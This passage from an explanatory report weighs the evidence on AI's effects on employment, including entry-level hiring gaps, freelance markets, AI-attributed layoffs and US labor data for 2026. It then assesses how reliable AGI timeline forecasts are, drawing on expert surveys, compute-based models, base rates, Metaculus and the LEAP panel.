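Allowing for education halves the estimated gap and makes it uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. One explanation is that something unrelated to AI has hurt graduates. Another is that AI is best at the written knowledge that people learn for a degree, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. A similar gap among young people in jobs that don't require a degree counts against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out.

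The sample has a larger share of large firms than the US economy and leaves out firms founded since 2021. The gap is also smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

### Denmark and the overall mix of jobs

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the same kind of damage and found almost none. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between people and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that didn't.

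*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* ruled out average labor market effects larger than 2% after two years, according to a summary published by the University of Chicago. This also held for heavy users and early-career jobs. The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reports that most employers in the occupations studied had introduced chatbots and that workers said they were more productive. Employers had also given people new work, such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the paper. Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average pay.

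The Budget Lab at Yale asks more broadly whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by co-authors of the lab's first report, reports that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 the lab still saw no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived.

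These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to at most about 1% of all jobs, which would barely show in the national job mix.

The Danish study has a different limitation, because it compares people who use chatbots with people who don't. If AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners throughout an occupation, both groups will face the same weaker market and the comparison will show no difference. Its surveys also ended in 2024, when most workers had chatbots and few had agents. The study is good evidence that chatbots didn't quickly cut the pay or hours of people who already had jobs, but much weaker evidence about who will get hired in 2029.

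### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies expand and hire less. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had more staff than they needed. Programmers, whose occupation is one of the most exposed to AI, would therefore have had a harder time finding jobs in 2023 even without it.

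In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. Their August update supports this, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms.

The boom is harder to rule out, because employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already moving differently during the pandemic. But by November 2022, exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier position relative to less exposed ones, so a simple return to normal would have ended by then.

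A general hiring freeze is another possible explanation. Any freeze hurts young people most because more of them are looking for their first job. Since 2022, US employers have hired and dismissed fewer people. A freeze would explain why young people have fared worse than older workers, but it less easily explains why those in exposed occupations have fared worse than other young people. AI probably accounts for some of the 19% gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

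### Freelance work

Freelance markets can react to AI sooner than ordinary employment because a client who no longer needs an illustrator doesn't post a job. In an early study of 1.4 million freelance listings from July 2021 to July 2023, demand for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with manual work after ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

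A longer study suggests a smaller fall in demand and more competition on price. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Hourly rates also became more useful for predicting who got hired, and education, experience and ratings became less so. A client who believes that AI will bring anyone's draft up to a decent standard has reason to choose a cheaper writer.

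On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a more optimistic study of the same website. It describes shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Among jobs of the same type posted in the same month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly contracts involved 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients were therefore mostly buying more work at about the same hourly rate.

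OpenAI and Upwork did this research themselves, and both gain from good news about AI and freelancing, because OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns fees on the contracts. The comparison can't show that AI makes projects bigger, because clients may be more likely to mention AI when a project is already large. It also leaves out clients who now use ChatGPT instead of posting a job. Growth in AI-related projects is compatible with the UCLA finding that demand fell in exposed categories.

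### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) attributes 54,694 planned cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025 and 71,683 since 2023. In March 2026, AI became the reason employers gave most often, with 15,341 cuts, or a quarter of the month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). AI was again the most common reason in May, when employers blamed it for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, according to CME Group (2026).

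The May figure alone is more than half of the total for 2023 to November 2025. But it equals only about 0.02% of employed Americans, and it counts announcements, which companies may act on slowly or not at all.

Reports sometimes exaggerate these numbers by accident. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) attributes about 50,000 of the layoffs announced in October 2025 to AI. Challenger's figures imply about 48,400 for the first ten months of 2025, so the article probably presents the year-to-date total as the total for October.

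Outsiders can rarely check the reasons companies give for job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, a practice known as "AI washing". Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned AI when discussing the large cuts of October 2025, but also said that some industries were correcting after the pandemic boom, according to Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025). Companies may also understate AI's role. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted less bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

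A company might also lay people off to pay for data centers. AI spending would have caused those layoffs, even though no agent had taken over anyone's work.

If AI were adding layoffs to the usual number, total cuts would probably have risen. From January to May 2026, employers announced 397,755 cuts, 43% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure included mass layoffs by the federal government, and without them the two years look similar. Some employers may therefore have started giving AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

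More convincing evidence would come from inside a company and show which tasks the laid-off people did, whether agents now do them, and whether the company has hired contractors or staff abroad. Few companies publish this. Even Klarna and Salesforce, which have said more than most, leave much of it unclear.

Surveys of workers don't rely on employers' excuses. In a poll of 1,250 employed US adults, about 3% reported losing a job because of AI, 6% had moved into a job AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). But the poll included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one and hadn't found another.

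### US employment in autumn 2026

Official figures show very little job growth but no rise in unemployment. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), published on December 4, reported that US employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, after rising by 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year, but this is less encouraging than it looks because the number with jobs also fell, by 123,000. The labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about a million people.

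Economists read this in opposite ways. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) suggests that employers may be cutting back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation.

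AI may be affecting these figures in both directions. Financial companies, which do a lot of office work that is exposed to AI, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, though the Bureau doesn't say why. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to spending on AI. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.4%, but that figure leaves out most of the young workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about.

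Job advertisements might give an earlier warning. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that advertisements already show some effect of AI automation. However, AI makes advertisements easier to write, so employers may post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

A shrinking labor force could make job losses from automation harder to see in the unemployment rate. If the US labor force kept shrinking by 0.6% a year, as it did in the year to November, employment could fall by about 4% by the end of 2033 without the rate rising. Companies that can't find enough clerks might welcome agents that do clerical work.

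### Forecasts for 2030 and after

The best-known forecasts of AI and jobs measure different things. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers for its Future of Jobs Report 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 how exposed jobs are to AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead, and the LEAP panel of AI experts has forecast how much people will use AI at work.

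| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Result | Does it assume near-AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | Jobs worldwide, 2025 to 2030, from all causes | 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million | No |
| IMF, January 2024 | Share of jobs exposed to AI; no target date | About 40% worldwide and 60% in rich countries | No |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2025 | US employment, 2024 to 2034 | Growth of 3.1%, or 5.2 million jobs | No; technology changes work gradually |
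| LEAP, 2025 | Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | Median of 18% | No fixed assumption; each expert allows for faster or slower progress |

Only the World Economic Forum and the Bureau forecast numbers of jobs, and neither headline figure isolates the effect of AI. The Forum's figure also includes the effects of aging populations, trade and climate policy. The Forum attributed just 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and related technology. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* quotes the Forum's forecast that 39% of workers' skills will change or become redundant by 2030, but workers can change skills without changing jobs, as when an accountant learns new software.

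The IMF thought about half of the exposed jobs could benefit from AI, so its 40% figure is not a forecast of job losses. LEAP's 18% figure doesn't measure whether AI will replace the people it assists.

All four forecasts also predate 2026, when agents improved rapidly. They are reasonable guides if AI spreads gradually, but offer little help if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 or Amodei is right that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, because both expect AI that can do nearly everything a junior employee does.

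In the bookkeeping example, extra demand can save jobs as long as each shop's books still need some human labor. Once they need none, shops could buy 32 times as much bookkeeping without creating any work for bookkeepers, who would need a different kind of job.

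## How far can forecasts of AGI be trusted?

Whether a bookkeeper still has work in 2033 depends heavily on when AGI arrives, and nobody has a track record of predicting that. But forecasters can be judged on nearer questions, such as AI test scores and AI companies' revenue. In the last two years, most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They were more accurate about jobs and economic growth, correctly expecting little change by now.

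### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with 18 months of results. Todd is a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
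| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

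Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who took a company head's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

One of Amodei's predictions fits that rule. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude reached that share at Anthropic, but not until September 2026, 18 months after he spoke. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts the prediction as a miss. Its other misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, but the site deliberately picks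 the loudest claims.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Getting from 2% to 4% takes a model about as much progress as getting from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees the first two-point gain and expects the same gain every six months would predict 10%.

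The misses in the table aren't independent, because they all come from the same period of fast progress. But forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022, 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, spent four months answering questions in a tournament on existential risk (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By the time 38 of the questions had answers, language models had done much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than the participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most then, too.

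Specialists have also had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026, Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that time horizons would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year, a forecast she abandoned within weeks, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of 2026. That will almost certainly not happen, but that wouldn't mean 10% was too high, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

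### What enthusiasts got right

One group was much better at forecasting AI's test scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them followers of the website AI Digest, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
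| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

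By contrast, they overestimated public concern, expecting it to rise about three times as high as it did. Epoch AI suggests that they had poorer data on the world outside AI laboratories than on test scores, for which past results are easy to find and extrapolate.

Across the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast test scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Accuracy in forecasting test scores therefore gives little reason to prefer one AGI date to another.

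The forecast that growth and employment would barely change by 2026 has the same limitation. It was right, but Todd also made it, even though he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. To tell the main views apart, forecasters would need to test predictions on which they differ, and most of those can't be checked until 2027 or later.

*AI 2027* is one of the few scenarios detailed enough to check year by year. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures it counted. Some lag was to be expected, because the story followed Kokotajlo's most likely dates and his median estimates were later. But some developments were faster than in the story. In September, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the story had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year at that point.

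In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that this would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the story's pace, or from about mid-2027 to autumn 2028 at 80%. But the grading covers only the part of the story whose dates have passed. The later chapters depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development, and a good match up to 2026 is weak evidence that this will happen.

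### Predictions that jobs would disappear

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake when using AI's abilities to predict its effect on jobs, expecting change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton spoke. He told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

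Hinton based his prediction about radiologists' whole job on reading scans, the part of it he knew best. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures, and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on features such as how much originality or dexterity the work requires.

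Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do, not of how many people would lose their jobs. Many readers took it as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would vanish, but ten years later US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. That growth refutes the popular reading more clearly than it refutes the estimate, which is hard to test because "perhaps a decade or two" sets no firm deadline.

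### Surveys of AI researchers

For dates decades away, forecasters have no recent trend that leads directly to the answer, so the simplest alternative is to ask people who build AI. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the first three rounds. In those rounds, AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

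| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment calls. The average can also hide disagreement. If half of the respondents give a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half give 10%, the average is 50%, even though no respondent gave that probability.

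Small changes in wording move the answers by decades. In every round, the forecast dates for automating occupations have been more than 60 years later than those for tasks, and the researchers don't know why. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date.

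Wording also changes forecasts of the same event. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which year the chance would reach 50%, and asked the others how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. The respondents were split at random, so readers can't treat the combined date of 2047 as accurate even to within a decade.

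Researchers' median date has also moved in both directions, from between 2040 and 2050 in a survey from 2012 and 2013 to a later date and then back. In 2019 another team asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and as a group they had moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Researchers who joined the survey that year said 2060, so anyone who looked only at their answers would have thought opinion was stable.

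*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review by the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. It describes a possible "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2023 date of 2047 fits this pattern, at 24 years away, but the 2016 and 2022 dates were 45 and 38 years away.

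These surveys' weakest assumption is that people who know how to build AI can also predict when it will reach a given level. Their forecasts for mathematics suggest otherwise. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, later published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

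Other forecasters did better on this question but still expected progress to be far too slow. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of the experts gave 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

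Researchers' forecast for one mathematics milestone was 28 years too late, which casts doubt on their other dates. But AGI won't necessarily come 28 years early too, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, and the researchers may have been less wrong about work such as negotiating or managing people.

### Comparing computers with the brain

In 2020 Cotra, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a three-step method to try to derive a date from computing power instead of opinion.

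1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the human brain as a guide.
2. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling prices, larger budgets and more efficient training methods.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount.

The first step, estimating how much computation it would take to train AGI, is by far the most uncertain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, or about 10⁹ seconds. If training AGI took no more than that, AGI would already exist, because by most estimates training GPT-4 took more. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over several estimates and gave most weight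 to those between the extremes.

The forecast date depends less than it may seem on how much computation AGI needs, because the amount developers can afford grows so fast. Suppose a developer needs 10³² operations and can afford 10²⁷ today, and that the amount it can afford grows tenfold every two years. It would reach 10³² in ten years. If it needed 10³⁵, a thousand times as much, it would take 16 years. If the amount grew tenfold every year instead, the two waits would be five and eight years.

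Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that others who have put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030. The dates moved earlier largely because companies increased spending and found more efficient methods faster than she had assumed. The weakest assumption is that enough computation will produce AGI. If agents can't learn on the job because nobody has found the right method, a larger training run may not help. Cotra's model also doesn't directly represent AI speeding up AI research, although later models, such as one by Davidson, do.

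### Base rates

Another approach is to ignore the details of AI and ask how often people succeed at something they have long been attempting. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If *n* years of attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956 and has gone 70 years without producing AGI. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 7/78 chance, or about 9%, that AGI arrives in the seven years from 2027 to 2033. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. In 2016, the same calculation would have put the 50% date at 2077. Each year without AGI moves that date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the record of failure is longer.

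In 2021 Davidson published a much more careful version for Open Philanthropy. He compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and counted attempts in several ways. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

The forecast from Laplace's rule depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting each year as one attempt gives 1966, when a few hundred people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, when companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If an attempt is instead a fixed amount of research, and the field does as much research from 2027 to 2033 as in its whole history before then, the rule gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, because the number of attempts doubles. The method is a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but recent progress is much better evidence than the number of years since 1956.

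### Metaculus and other forecasting communities

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. On a question about AGI, users say how likely each possible date is, and the site combines their answers. The site scores forecasts once the event happens, so users have a reason to give their real opinion. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026.

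The forecast date moved 37 years earlier in about six years, which suggests that users reacted too slowly. If they could have predicted that next year's date would be earlier, they should have moved their forecasts at once. Some of the shift may have been unpredictable, since dates on forecasting sites often changed suddenly after the release of an important model.

Metaculus has a good record on questions that end within a year or two. The weakest assumption behind its AGI forecast is that this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The 2022 tournament is a reason to doubt this, because people with proven forecasting skill did worst on AI. The forecast date is also for when AI meets a particular list of achievements, which is a lower bar for AGI than many definitions set. Forecasting sites need such a list so that everyone can agree when the event has happened.

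Someone who forecasts hundreds of elections and inflation figures soon learns how accurate their forecasts are, but AGI can arrive only once. One common score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If AGI arrives by 2033, a person who gave it an 80% chance will score 0.04 and a person who gave it 5% will score 0.90, but that one result can't show whether the first person was skilled or lucky.

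AI may soon make most of these forecasts. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, with general models about six months behind. Alexander thinks researchers now need to find out how much worse AI forecasters do on other kinds of question. When predicting AGI dates, AI forecasters, like people, have no earlier AGI forecasts to learn from.

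### What LEAP's date of 2050 means

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel whether and when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

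To get ordinary probabilities, a reader has to multiply by 80%.

| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | About 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only between 2050 and 2065. Its chance of AGI by the end of 2033 must be below 20%, and is probably well below. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median.

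The panel is much more cautious than Kokotajlo, who in early 2026 gave a 63% chance that AGI, by his own definition, would arrive by January 2033. Their definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

The panel has also underestimated progress on a shorter-term question. In the same survey, experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey closed. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but on METR's latest trend it would already have done so.

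Over nine months, the panel's experts and superforecasters both somewhat raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. All of them answered months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so the 2050 date doesn't reflect that finding.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI comes before 2100. AI Impacts asked its respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown in AI development. A forecast without such assumptions has to include the chance that governments or companies slow that development.

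The plain probability is an average of the two cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2033 if nobody slows development, and 20% if somebody slows it a lot. If the chance of a major slowdown is 25%, the plain forecast is:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Reporting the 60% without the condition would make this forecaster sound more confident than they are. Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give unconditional forecasts of 60% and 50%, because only one of them expects governments to act.

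Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model shows why the size of a slowdown matters. The delay already breaks the condition on the AI Futures Project's forecast. But smaller experiments and work at other companies continue, and Lifland estimated the effect at only two or three days. If this were the only slowdown, a forecast with that condition would hardly differ from one without it.

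The delay matters more as a sign of what might follow. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown, and the statement says the tools don't yet exist. An international agreement that held back large training runs for two years would move the plain date much further than Anthropic's six-week delay.

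A conditional forecast is also harder to prove wrong. If governments stop large training runs in early 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast for that year will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition won't have been met. But if the only slowdowns are delays of a few days, like Anthropic's, and there is still no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028, the forecast will have been wrong.

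The condition can also mislead because governments are more likely to act if AI improves alarmingly fast. If nobody has slowed development by 2030, one reason may be that AI turned out less powerful than people feared. The probability of AGI by 2033 if nobody slows development could therefore be lower than it would be if governments promised today never to interfere. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the problems AI forecasters have yet to master.

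### Combining forecasts

A reader who can't decide between forecasters can average their probabilities. If the three main views corresponded to an 80%, a 35% and a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2033 (numbers invented for this example), the average would be 40%. The third view is mainly about how quickly people adopt AI, so someone could hold it and still expect AGI to exist by 2033.

With equal weights, the combined chance is:

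(80% + 35% + 5%) / 3 = 40%

If the reader thinks the first view deserves half of the weight, the second 30% and the third 20%, it is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 5% = 51.5%

Changing the weights adds about 12 percentage points, so the weights matter, but much less than the choice of a single view. Giving the first view only a fifth of the weight and splitting the rest equally still results in 32%.

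Some forecasters convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, instead of averaging the probabilities. The odds here are 4, 0.54 and 0.053, and their geometric mean is about 0.48, or a chance of 33%. That is seven points below the simple average because this method gives more weight to confident forecasts, and 5% is further from even odds than 80% is. Neither method is clearly right for a question like this, so a combined figure of 40% is no more precise than "somewhere between a third and a half".

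Averaging forecasters' dates for AGI works badly. If one forecaster's median is 2028 and another's is 2060, the average is 2044, which both may consider unlikely. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median date to include.

New evidence should change the weights only if the three views gave it different chances of occurring. Suppose the reader starts with equal weights, and something happens in 2027 that the first view had given a 40% chance and the other two had each given 20%. The first view's weight should rise to one half and the others' should fall to a quarter each, which raises the combined chance of AGI by 2033 from 40% to 50%. The forecasters' success on test scores and the small effect of AI on employment so far do little to settle the question, because all three views predicted them about equally well.

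Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated this share at 26% for August, counting work that Claude led under human supervision. A company using this trigger would also have to decide in advance whether such work counts as automated, because people would have a reason to argue about it once the figure neared 50%.
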